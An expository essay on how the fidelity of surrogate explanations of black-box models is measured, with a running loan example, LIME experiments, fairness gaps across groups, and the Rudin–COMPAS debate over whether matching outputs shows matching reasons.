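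The number of rules and conditions depends on how a method handles numerical features. Suppose a model rejects people who earn between 20,000 and 30,000. Yang and van Leeuwen count a range with two ends as one condition. In decision sets, each condition has a single threshold, so the same range takes two conditions. If incomes are first divided into bands of 5,000, the range takes two rules with one condition each. Lal and Mithal divide every numerical feature into three bands, which keeps down the number of possible rules but also limits what the network can learn.

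**Compound features.** "Listed postcode" is one condition only because someone has already turned the list into a yes/no feature. If the list has 40 postcodes and the data contain only the postcode itself, S2 becomes 40 rules, while S1 still has one. Yang and van Leeuwen's software normally gives each category its own yes/no feature, but they mention that users can create features for groups of categories. The diagnosis rules in *Interpretable Decision Sets* use body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. A threshold on this index counts as one condition, but no finite set of rules with separate thresholds on weight and height could reproduce it exactly.

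Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, introduced the nested, two-level rule format that MUSE uses. They note that it can't express anything ordinary rules can't, but they expect it to give more compact explanations. S3 in this format reads "for listed postcodes: refuse if past default; refuse if no past default". A reader sees three conditions, but the official count is still four because the outer condition is counted again for every inner rule. The maximum width falls from two to one. Similarly, a full decision tree with three levels of tests has seven tests on the page, but it has eight rules with 24 conditions if each path counts as a rule, as it does for Yang and van Leeuwen.

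**Overlap.** Suppose a rule set for 1,000 applicants has two rules, "refuse if listed postcode" and "refuse if past default". Each rule covers 100 applicants, and 80 of them are covered by both. The fraction overlap divides those 80 by all 1,000 applicants, which gives 0.08 and would satisfy the limit of 0.10 that Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec used in tuning. Zhang and Gionis instead divide by the 120 applicants that either rule covers, which gives 0.67. The first formula makes rules that cover few people look almost separate even when they cover nearly the same people.

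Someone who compares two explanations under one set of conventions can avoid most of these problems. Comparing counts from different papers is much riskier.

### The case for short rule sets

One advantage of short rule sets is that their correctness is easier to check. Anybody can read S1 in full and work out what it implies about the bank's model. One made-up application, from a past defaulter in an unlisted postcode, is then enough to refute it. Nobody could check 12,802 rules this way. Lakkaraju and Caruana appeal to the same human limits when they argue that a decision tree with a hundred levels cannot count as interpretable. Limiting an explanation's size makes it checkable, but somebody still has to check it, which requires access to the black box.

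A reader can detect one kind of fault, a surplus condition, from the rules alone. *No silver bullet* requires an explanation drawn from an interpretable model to be logically correct and irreducible, meaning that removing any part would lose the guarantee of the same output. S3's first rule fails this test for an applicant with a listed postcode and a past default, because it cites both facts when the postcode alone guarantees a refusal under S3. Removing the surplus condition gives S2 again. S1 passes, however, because the test compares the explanation with the rule set's own outputs.

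The other argument for small size is that it guards against overfitting, which happens when a model learns accidents of its examples that do not recur in new cases. With enough rules, a surrogate can memorise every applicant. Yang and van Leeuwen use a principle called minimum description length to decide how many rules the data justify. They look for the rule set that minimises

*L*(rules) + *L*(outputs, given the rules),

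where *L* is a length in bits. With 20 numerical features and 20 possible thresholds for each, their code spends about 15 bits on a rule with one threshold and about 25 on a rule with two. A rule earns its place only if it saves more bits than it costs by making the outputs easier to predict.

This justifies balancing size against fit, but not always preferring fewer rules. Yang and van Leeuwen compared their method with eight others on 31 data sets. On a data set of handwritten digits, the software they used for decision sets produced about 14 conditions in total and scored 0.52, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Their own method used about 151 conditions and scored 0.99. When they compare sizes, they leave out any model that scores more than 0.1 below theirs, because a model's small size matters little if it hardly works.

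Overfitting is also a smaller danger for surrogates than for models of the world. Records of who repaid a loan are limited and noisy, whereas the bank's model always gives the same answer for the same application, and the staff can submit as many made-up applications as they like. S1's fault doesn't come from overfitting, since S1 would again agree with the model about 96% of the time on another 1,000 applicants like the first 1,000.

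Limiting the length of rules too strictly can make an explanation worse. REFNE, one of the methods that Vilone and Longo tested, allows at most three conditions per rule because its inventors thought longer rules unintelligible. Its rules covered every input on only four of the 15 data sets, which Vilone and Longo attribute to the cap, and it found no acceptable rules on a chess data set. It also produced thousands of rules on ten of the data sets, so its rules were short but its explanations were not. C4.5Rule-PANE produced the largest rule sets of all the methods and did best on fidelity.

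## How surrogate fidelity is computed and which choices change it

Nobody can compute fidelity without running the black box, which gives it a clear advantage over a rule count. If *f* is the black box and *g* is the surrogate, then

fidelity = 1 − E[*d*(*g*(*x*), *f*(*x*))], with *x* drawn from *μ*.

Here *d* measures the disagreement between two outputs, *μ* is the evaluation distribution (the inputs used in the score and their frequencies), and E is the average over those inputs. The evaluator chooses both *d* and *μ*, and depending on that choice, S1 can score anything from 0% to 100%.

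### Labels, probabilities and numbers

For class labels such as "grant" and "refuse", *d* is normally 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ, so fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models agree. Craven and Shavlik used this version. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) also uses it, with three-level decision trees as surrogates.

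Many black boxes output a probability, which a threshold then turns into a label. With a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count as full agreement, while 0.49 and 0.51 count as complete disagreement. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, instead compares the probabilities themselves, using the squared difference (*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))². If the black box's probabilities were right, this would be the expected extra loss from forecasting with the surrogate instead, as measured by the Brier score, a standard score for forecasts.

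*ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the squared Hellinger distance for probabilities, which gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1. A gap between 1% and 11% counts more than five times as much as one between 45% and 55%, although the squared difference is the same. *ExplainReduce* also calls the average disagreement "fidelity", so lower fidelity is better in that paper.

For numerical outputs, a common choice is R², calculated in the same way as Eshbaugh's linearity score, so a surrogate that always answers with the black box's average output scores 0 and a worse one has a negative score. Both *φ-Table* (2025) and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measure fidelity this way. Munoz and colleagues instead divide each error by the larger of the two outputs:

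1 − (1/*N*) Σ |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| / max(|*f*(*x*)|, |*g*(*x*)|).

These two formulas can give very different results. Suppose a black box predicts medical costs of 100 for half of its patients and 110 for the rest, and the surrogate predicts 105 for everyone. The surrogate captures none of the differences between patients, and its R² is 0, but its score under the second formula is about 95%. The second formula also depends on where the scale's zero is. If the black box predicts 10 °C and the surrogate 20 °C, the score is 50%, but with the same temperatures in kelvins it is 97%.

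Dembinsky and colleagues found other measures, including the correlation between the two models' outputs, in the 34 publications they grouped under agreement of outputs. This correlation can be perfect even when the outputs differ, as when a surrogate always gives half the black box's number.

### Is 96% a good score?

S1's fidelity of 96% sounds high, but the bank's model refuses only 100 of the 1,000 applicants, so an "explanation" with no rules at all, "grant everyone", already reaches 90%. The following measures take this into account in different ways:

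| Measure | S1 | "Grant everyone" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 96% | 90% |
| Improvement over "grant everyone" | 0.60 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0 |
| Share of the model's refusals that the surrogate also refuses | 80% | 0% |
| Balanced fidelity | 89% | 50% |

The improvement is the share of the gap between the baseline and perfect agreement that S1 closes, (0.96 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.60. Cohen's kappa has the same form, but its baseline is the agreement expected if the two models' decisions were independent and each kept its own refusal rate. S1 and the bank's model each refuse 10% of applicants, so they would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.78. Balanced fidelity is the average of S1's agreement rates on the bank model's refusals (80 of 100) and grants (880 of 900).

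The 96% alone makes S1 look like a near-perfect copy. An improvement of 0.60 looks mediocre, since S1 still makes 40% as many errors as "grant everyone". A kappa of 0.78 counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale. For a regulator who wants to know why people are refused, the most useful figure is probably the 80%, because S1 would grant loans to the other 20 refused applicants.

S1's kappa of 0.78 is due entirely to the correlation between postcodes and defaults among these applicants. S1 uses only past defaults, and the bank's model uses only postcodes. If defaults were no more common in listed postcodes than elsewhere, the two would agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and kappa would be 0.

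The choice between raw agreement and kappa can reverse a ranking. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. On one type of question, they agreed in 82.3% of 3,232 cases, with a kappa of 0.35. On another, they agreed in 80.8% of 2,829 cases, but kappa was higher, at 0.42.

### The same surrogate on other inputs

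Changing the evaluation distribution can matter more than changing the formula. Here is the plain agreement between each surrogate and the bank's model on four collections of applicants:

| Applicants | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's 1,000 applicants | 96% | 100% |
| Same rates of listed postcodes and past defaults, but no correlation | 82% | 100% |
| All four combinations of postcode and default record equally common | 50% | 100% |
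| Only people with a listed postcode or a past default, but not both | 0% | 100% |

On the second collection, S1 does worse than "grant everyone", which still scores 90%. The bank's own applicants are the right choice for measuring how often S1 will give a wrong prediction in everyday business, but a poor one for telling S1 from S2, because 96% of them get the same answer from both.

*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of test images can change fidelity for a real network. It explains a vision network's yes/no decision about one class of image, such as "school bus", with a scorecard on which recognisable parts of the image earn points. Balanced fidelity was about 99% when the test images without the class came from a random sample. Most of these were easy to reject. Wheels, for example, appeared in under 1% of the random images but in 78% of the images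 of other road vehicles. Against closely related classes, fidelity was 96.1% for beagles and 92.8% for school buses. Against the five classes nearest to each in the network's final layer, it fell to 67% and 85%, where random guessing would score 50%. The 67% is the most relevant figure for someone who needs to know why the network calls a dog a beagle and not some other hound.

Evaluators must also choose whether to score a surrogate on the inputs used to fit it or on new ones. *φ-Table* uses the fitting inputs, whereas Burger draws a new sample. Agreement on new inputs is better evidence of fidelity, because overfitting cannot produce it.

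### Local surrogates and LIME

A local surrogate only has to match the black box around one input, so somebody has to define "around". The best-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works as follows:

1. Describe the input as a list of components that are present, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
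2. Make many variants of it by removing components at random.
3. Run the black box on every variant.
4. Give each variant *z* a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original input *x*: *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/*σ*²).
5. Find the linear formula *g*, with at most *K* components, that makes the weighted error Σ *π*(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² as small as possible.

The explanation is the list of components in *g* with their weights. *K* limits its size, and *σ*, the kernel width, determines how quickly variants count for less as they get further from the input being explained. Some model behaviour can't be explained this way, whatever the settings. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which can't be explained by the presence or absence of patches.

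If an applicant has a listed postcode and a past default, and LIME removes these two facts separately and together, the bank's model refuses every variant that keeps the postcode and approves the rest. The linear formula therefore fits perfectly with a weight of 1 on the postcode and 0 on the default. LIME identifies the correct reason here because its artificial applicants lack the correlation that raises S1's fidelity.

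Ribeiro and colleagues note that a surrogate can match the black box locally without matching it globally. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true only if the global match is perfect. For example, S1 has a global fidelity of 96% but fails to match the black box for every past defaulter from an unlisted postcode.

The kernel width has a large effect on measured fidelity. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, varied it on five data sets and measured the root mean squared error, a typical size of the gap between LIME's output and the black box's probability. Two of their fifteen combinations of data and model were:

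| Kernel width | Wine data, neural network | Liver patients, naive Bayes model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 0.101 | 0.449 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.296 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.088 |
| LIME's default (2.7 and 2.5) | 0.499 | 0.025 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.023 |

On the wine data, LIME looks good in a small neighbourhood and very poor in a large one. On the liver data, it looks worst at a width of 0.3 and best at 4.0, probably because the naive Bayes model gives nearly the same output almost everywhere far from the input, and a flat line fits those outputs well. Shrestha and colleagues argue that LIME's default width is too large to count as local. If they are right, we can learn little from the 0.025 about the surroundings of any one patient.

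These errors also need a baseline. Always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. LIME's error of 0.811 is therefore larger than if we had guessed 0.5 without a surrogate. An error this large is possible because a linear formula can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

R² already includes the baseline. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used it to score LIME's linear surrogates for a neural network on eight data sets, with scores from 0.24 for handwritten digits to 0.89 for diabetes. A decision tree scored higher than the linear surrogate on Californian house prices (0.89 against 0.30) but lower on the diabetes data (0.56 against 0.89). Their formula counts all the variants equally, although LIME gives nearby variants more weight when it fits the surrogate, so the score measures fit over a different neighbourhood from the one the surrogate was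 built for.

### Why an average can miss the explained input

Burger measured how fidelity changes with distance from the explained input. The black box was a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points on a plane. Burger picked 50 inputs on which the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, and fitted a logistic regression around each as the surrogate. Burger trained each surrogate on 3,000 points drawn from a Gaussian distribution around its input, with a standard deviation of 1, and scored it on 4,500 new points from the same distribution.

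Besides the squared disagreement *D*, Burger computed a skill score, 1 − *D*(surrogate)/*D*(reference). The reference always outputs the black box's average probability over the fitting points.

| Distance from the explained input | Share of points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
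| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Near the explained input, the surrogates' disagreement with the network was twice the neighbourhood average. The surrogates were off by 0.19 on average at the explained inputs, where the network's probability is about 0.5.

The average hardly reflects this because it weights each region by its share of the points. The innermost region contributes 0.043 × 0.1094, or about 0.005, to the total of 0.054. A surrogate that was perfect there and no better elsewhere would only lower the total to 0.049. The problem gets much worse with more features. In a Gaussian cloud with ten features, about 1.5 points in a billion lie within 0.3 of the centre, so a sample of ordinary size would contain none.

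Thresholding the network's probabilities into yes/no labels also changes the measured fidelity. When Burger compared the same surrogates with the labels instead of the probabilities, the squared disagreement near the explained inputs rose from 0.1094 to 0.2025. A surrogate that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25 against the labels.

Burger's 50 inputs all lay on the boundary between the two classes, where the network's output changes quickly, so the result does not show that local surrogates are generally worst close to the input they explain. In the middle of a crescent, the output is nearly constant, and the surrogate might match it best close to the input. Still, people whose applications were narrowly rejected are close to such a boundary, and they have good reason to ask what would have changed the decision.

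In a second experiment, Burger checked whether the artificial inputs were possible. The data were American census records with five numerical features: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 variants with a Gaussian sampler that varies the features independently, and 5,000 with one that preserves their correlations. With the first sampler, 72.86% of the variants broke physical constraints, and with the second, 73.20% did, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses, which the records do not allow.

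When someone has no capital gains and no capital losses, random noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three variants out of four. Preserving the correlations does not prevent this. Fidelity on such a sample mostly measures agreement between the surrogate and the model on people who cannot exist. Resampling the 150 most similar real records produced no violations, and LIME's own sampler, on six features that did not include capital gains or losses, had a violation rate of only 0.2%.

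Unusual inputs can be useful for testing a surrogate if they could occur in practice. A past defaulter from an unlisted postcode is rare among the bank's applicants, but testing on such a person shows S1's flaw. No applicant can have a negative number of past defaults, so including one would not help test S1.

In the third experiment, Burger used LIME to explain a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and scored each surrogate on the 50 most similar real people. Shuffling the feature values among the artificial neighbours changed which feature came first in 20.4% of the explanations, compared with 8.0% when Burger only drew a new sample. The squared disagreement hardly changed, from 0.00642 to 0.00656. With LIME's own sampler, a different feature came first in 90% of the explanations, and the disagreement rose to 0.01718. Surrogates with similar fidelity can thus give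 different reasons, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) likewise finds that agreement on predictions does not imply agreement on which inputs matter.

### Fidelity for different groups of people

S1 agrees with the bank's model on 80% of the applicants from listed postcodes and on 98% of everyone else. If most people in the listed postcodes belong to one ethnic group, that group gets much worse explanations than the overall 96% suggests.

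Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four data sets. The black boxes predicted whether people earn over $50,000 (48,842 records), pass the bar exam (20,427), die in intensive care (21,139) or reoffend (6,150). Balagopalan and colleagues compared the sexes in the income and intensive-care data, five racial groups in the bar exam data and two in the reoffending data. They explained neural networks and logistic regressions with two local methods and two kinds of global surrogate, and reported two types of gap:

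- *Gap from the average:* overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-served group.
- *Gap between groups:* the difference in fidelity between two groups, averaged over all pairs.

They measured fidelity both by agreement at a threshold of 0.5 and by AUROC, which needs no threshold. AUROC is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random input that the black box labels "yes" than to a random one that it labels "no". Because only the order of the scores matters, a surrogate that halves all of the black box's probabilities has a perfect AUROC, even though it never reaches 0.5 and so never answers "yes". Some of their results, in percentage points, were:

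| Prediction | Black box and surrogate | Gap from average (agreement) | Gap between groups (agreement) | Gap between groups (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | neural network, LIME | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Bar exam | neural network, LIME | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Death in intensive care | logistic regression, decision tree | 0.6 | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Reoffending | neural network, LIME | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

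The gap for income is seven times larger when measured by agreement than by AUROC, while the gap for intensive care is seven times larger by AUROC than by agreement. Reporting only the measure with the smaller gap could make either set of explanations look fair.

The worst-served group can be the larger one. With two groups, the worst-served group's gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the data. For income, the gap from the average (6.9) is a third of the gap between the groups (20.6), so the better-served group made up a third of the records and must be the women. Class imbalance may be part of the reason. Far fewer women than men in these records earn over $50,000, so a surrogate that usually predicts "no" will agree with the black box more often about women. In that case, the gap in agreement is weaker evidence of a difference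 in explanation quality than it seems.

Imbalance can also make a gap disappear. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted the bar exam data to features that carry no information about race, every model gave the same answer for everyone. The gaps were zero because the predictions had no variation to explain.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), which studies other kinds of explanation, uses pairs of sentences that are identical except for words such as "she" and "he", so any gap between the groups is much less likely to come from differences in their inputs. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated the data so that they could vary one possible cause at a time. The gaps in LIME's fidelity grew when the training data left out part of the disadvantaged group's range, when the same feature had a different effect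 in each group, and when the black box lacked a relevant feature. The effects were larger for neural networks than for linear models.

Balagopalan and colleagues retrained LIME's surrogates with extra weight on the cases they had got wrong, which reduced the gaps in fidelity between groups for neural networks on three of the four data sets. Balancing the groups in the training data did little overall to reduce the gaps for decision trees. Limiting LIME to fewer features made the gaps larger, so a smaller explanation may score better on size but be less faithful for one group.

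The amount of harm such gaps cause is less certain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on explained predictions, and estimated that unequal explanations could lead to over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants, or about one in 300. The estimate depends on assumptions about human behaviour taken from studies of a different task.

### What to report with a fidelity score

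Two evaluators can compute different fidelities for the same surrogate without either making a mistake. Readers can interpret a score only if they know the following:

- *Inputs:* whether they are real or artificial, how far they lie from the explained input, and whether the evaluator also used them to fit the surrogate.
- *Loss:* how the formula measures disagreement, and whether a higher or a lower score is better.
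- *Threshold:* the probability at which an output becomes a "yes", if the evaluator compares labels.
- *Baseline:* the score of a constant answer on the same inputs.
- *Averaging:* how much weight each class, region and group of people gets, with separate scores for those that matter to the user.

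## Why matching outputs does not show matching reasons

People usually compute a surrogate's fidelity because they want to learn the black box's reasons. Their inference runs like this:

1. The surrogate's outputs agree closely with the black box's outputs.
2. The surrogate uses certain features.
3. Therefore the black box uses those features.

*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) uses random forests as surrogates for a neural network that scores writing. The forests work from observable features of the text, and the researchers interpreted those features only after the surrogates had reached an R² of 0.81 to 0.95 on held-out texts. This check is sensible, because a surrogate that misses most of what a network does is a poor guide to it. Shrestha and colleagues go a little further and treat a 32% cut in the typical error of local surrogates as a gain in faithfulness.

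Lakkaraju and Bastani point out that such work assumes a surrogate will show a model's bias if it matches the model closely enough. S1, the loan explanation that attributes decisions to past defaults, is a counterexample with a fidelity of 96%.

### Where S1's 96% comes from

S1 gives a false reason for all 80 of the refusals it gets right. It owes its high score to the people who happened to apply. Keep the totals at 100 applicants from listed postcodes and 100 with a past default, and let *k* be the number who belong to both groups. S1 and the bank's model disagree about everyone who belongs to exactly one group, so

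agreement = 1 − 2(100 − *k*)/1,000 = 0.8 + 0.002*k*.

In the original example *k* is 80. If postcode and default record are independent, only a tenth of the people in listed postcodes have a past default, and *k* is 10.

| Applicants | Original | Independent | Bank's model | S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed postcode and past default | 80 | 10 | refuse | refuse |
| Listed postcode, no past default | 20 | 90 | refuse | grant |
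| Past default, other postcode | 20 | 90 | grant | refuse |
| Neither | 880 | 810 | grant | grant |
| S1's agreement with the model | 96% | 82% | | |

The explanation with no rules, "grant everyone", scores 90% in both cases, so S1 beats it only when *k* is above 50. Neither the model nor S1 changes as *k* varies. When *k* reaches 100, S1 has perfect fidelity, but the reason it gives is still false.

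### Perfect agreement from different inputs

Lakkaraju and Bastani's first theorem is a general version of that last case. Take two numerical inputs. The value of *x*₁ comes from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0, and *x*₂ always equals *x*₁. The black box *B* reads one input and the explanation *E* reads the other:

- *B*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 if *x*₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.
- *E*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 if *x*₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

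Write *L*(*E*, *B*) for the probability that the two outputs differ, so that fidelity is 1 − *L*(*E*, *B*). They differ only if one input is negative and the other is not. Since *x*₂ = *x*₁, that never happens, and

*L*(*E*, *B*) = 0.

The fidelity is 100%, yet *B* ignores *x*₁ and *E* ignores *x*₂. For the input (1, −1), *B* returns 0 and *E* returns 1, but such an input has probability zero. A larger sample does not help, because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal in every sample from this distribution. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's interpretation, users would object to *x*₂ and welcome *x*₁, so users who are shown *E* could accept a model they would otherwise reject.

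Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, and a single substitute must be very closely correlated with the original to work this well. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are normal with correlation *ρ*, the two rules disagree with probability arccos(*ρ*)/π. A correlation of 0.9 gives only 86% agreement, and 98% agreement requires a correlation of about 0.998. But a surrogate may be able to reconstruct the feature the black box uses by combining several others that are each only loosely related to it.

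### How much room the correlations leave

The second theorem covers this more realistic situation. Call an explanation or a model acceptable if it contains the features users want and none that they object to. Suppose that *B* is not acceptable. The theorem limits how far the best acceptable explanation, *E*₊, can be from *B*:

*L*(*E*₊, *B*) ≤ *L*(*E*, *B*) + 2ε_R + ε_A.

If the right-hand side is no larger than the disagreement users will tolerate, a misleading explanation with satisfactory fidelity exists. The terms mean the following:

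- *L*(*E*, *B*) is the disagreement between *B* and the best readable explanation of it, with no restriction on features. It is large if *B* is too complicated for any readable explanation.
- ε_R = *L*(*B*₊, *B*) is the restriction error, where *B*₊ is the best acceptable black box. *B*₊ can be as complicated as necessary. The error is small if the permitted features contain enough information to reconstruct the objectionable ones.
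- ε_A = *L*(*E*₊, *B*₊) − *L*(*E*′, *B*₊), where *E*′ is the best readable explanation of *B*₊. This is the price of keeping the explanation of *B*₊ acceptable. Lakkaraju and Bastani expect it to be small, since *B*₊ does not use the objectionable features anyway.

The proof needs only one fact. If two models give different outputs for an input, any third model must differ from at least one of them, so a detour through a third model never makes the total disagreement smaller. Therefore

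*L*(*E*₊, *B*) ≤ *L*(*E*₊, *B*₊) + ε_R
= *L*(*E*′, *B*₊) + ε_A + ε_R
≤ *L*(*E*, *B*₊) + ε_A + ε_R
≤ *L*(*E*, *B*) + 2ε_R + ε_A.

The third line holds because *E*′ matches *B*₊ at least as well as *E* does. (The published paper has the two terms of ε_A the wrong way round, and its proof inherits the slip, but the bound is correct.)

Suppose the bank's customers object only to the use of postcodes. S2 is readable and exact, so *L*(*E*, *B*) is 0. The best model without postcodes is S1, so ε_R is 0.04, and S1 is already readable, so ε_A is 0. The theorem guarantees an acceptable explanation with at most 8% disagreement, and S1 achieves 4%. In the independent version, the best model without postcodes is "grant everyone", so ε_R rises to 0.10 and the guaranteed limit rises to 20%. This guarantee is useless because an explanation without rules achieves 10%.

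Both theorems are about what can exist. They do not imply that most surrogates with high fidelity are wrong. An algorithm that maximized only fidelity would choose S2 over S1, provided someone had given it the postcodes. But an algorithm may also have to limit the number of rules. If listing the 40 postcodes takes 40 rules, an algorithm that trades fidelity against size may well choose S1.

### Wrong reasons and trust

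Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations would mislead people. They had built their bail model, which uses race and gender, from the records of about 32,000 people released by American state courts between 1990 and 2009. The model was a readable rule set, so they could show it to some participants for comparison. One of its rules classed African American men who did not pay rent as risky.

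The participants were law students. In a preliminary survey, they ranked race and gender highest among the features a bail model should leave out, and earlier jail terms and missed court dates highest among those it should include. The model used race and gender and left out jail terms and missed court dates. Forty-one students then saw either the model or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

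| Shown to participants | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity on held-out cases | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The 41 students were split among four conditions, so the groups were small. The percentages fit groups of 11, 10, 10 and 9, which leaves one student unaccounted for and would make the 88% eight students out of nine. Groups this small cannot show a real difference between 70% and 88%, but the gap between one in 11 and eight in nine is too wide to attribute to chance.

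The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the explanations were correlational and not causal, but this made little difference. The students' written comments suggest that they decided mainly by whether race and gender appeared in an explanation. The fidelity scores could not have helped them, because all three lie within 1.6 points of each other. Even Explanation 2, which has the highest fidelity and led most students to the right verdict, names two features that the model does not use. The owner of an unfair model could also choose a misleading surrogate to make the model look fair.

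### Rudin's argument and the COMPAS score

Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can read. One reason is that an explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so people can't rely on the explanation and therefore can't rely on the model either. The other is that even a surrogate that performs almost identically to the black box may use completely different features.

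The argument about features is much stronger than the other. Of the 100 people the bank refuses, 20 would have got a loan under S1, so they know that S1 does not explain their refusal. For the other 80, S1 gives the right output for the wrong reason. They cannot tell this from their letters, and counting disagreements does not detect it.

Rudin's real-world example is the accusation that COMPAS relies on race. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the regression behind that accusation. The regression modelled the odds of a medium or high score for 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, from race, gender, age, previous offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. Being black multiplied the odds by 1.61. For a man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no previous offences and no later one, that raises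 the probability from about 18% to 26%, the 45% increase that ProPublica reported.

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which Rudin wrote with Caroline Wang and Beau Coker, repeated ProPublica's regression and also found a large effect of race. But ProPublica had sorted ages into three bands, and the scores seem to fall steeply with age among the young. By the study's estimate, an 18-year-old gets about 0.9 points more on the scale for violent crime than a 24-year-old with the same record, though both are in ProPublica's "under 25" band. If black defendants tend to be younger within a band, the estimated effect of race will include some of the effect of age.

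Rudin, Wang and Coker then subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each of two COMPAS scores and used four types of model to predict what remained, with and without race as an input. Leaving out race raised the typical error every time, but only by 2% to 3%. They suspect that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) raises the possibility that another model could imitate COMPAS just as well without using race.

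### Objections to Rudin

The rebuttal has the same limit, because a good imitation of COMPAS that does not use race does not show that COMPAS ignores race, just as S1 does not show that the bank ignores postcodes. Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, raised a similar problem with another of the study's tests. The researchers had compared models with and without age to check that their estimate had captured the whole effect of age, but both sets of models included age at first arrest, which could partly stand in for age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that they had looked for a dependence on age at first arrest and found none.

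It is also doubtful that ProPublica offered its regression as a surrogate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* describes the aim as finding a possible relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other factors. Such a relationship concerns who gets high scores, and it can exist even if the program never receives anyone's race. Northpointe's published formula for its violence score has no term for race, but it has one for work and education, which Rudin, Wang and Coker consider highly correlated with race. They are right that the regression cannot establish what COMPAS uses. The disparity could still be real, although the regression's coarse age bands are a reason to doubt its size. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica's article, goes further and attributes the whole finding of bias to faulty statistics.

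Rudin states that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that particles do not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure and volume. Sullivan contrasts the law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that counted pollution from roads only up to five kilometres away but pollution from farms much further. That simplification shifted blame from roads to farms, and the modellers later removed it.

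By this standard, an explanation may distort a black box as long as it gets the features that make the difference right. A surrogate that left out one odd exception in the bank's rules could meet the standard. S1 fails because it replaces the only feature that matters. Sullivan's objection therefore weakens Rudin's argument from imperfect fidelity but not her argument from different features. Sullivan also finds that the leading feature-attribution methods often fail this standard.

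*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Giving up COMPAS seems to sacrifice little accuracy, since Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. Those rules are a replacement for COMPAS, and their equal accuracy does not make them an explanation of it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a small loss in performance elsewhere. Its black box reached an AUROC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature. Predictors built from the black box's explanations performed nearly as well as the black box, so the study favours keeping the black box and explaining it. This supports the view that explanations can retain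 most of a model's predictive power, but it does not address Rudin's point about features, because S1 also retains most of the bank model's predictive power.

### Testing on wider inputs

Evaluators can break the correlations between features by drawing each feature's value separately, much as LIME removes words or image patches at random. Fidelity on such inputs is far better evidence about the model's reasons.

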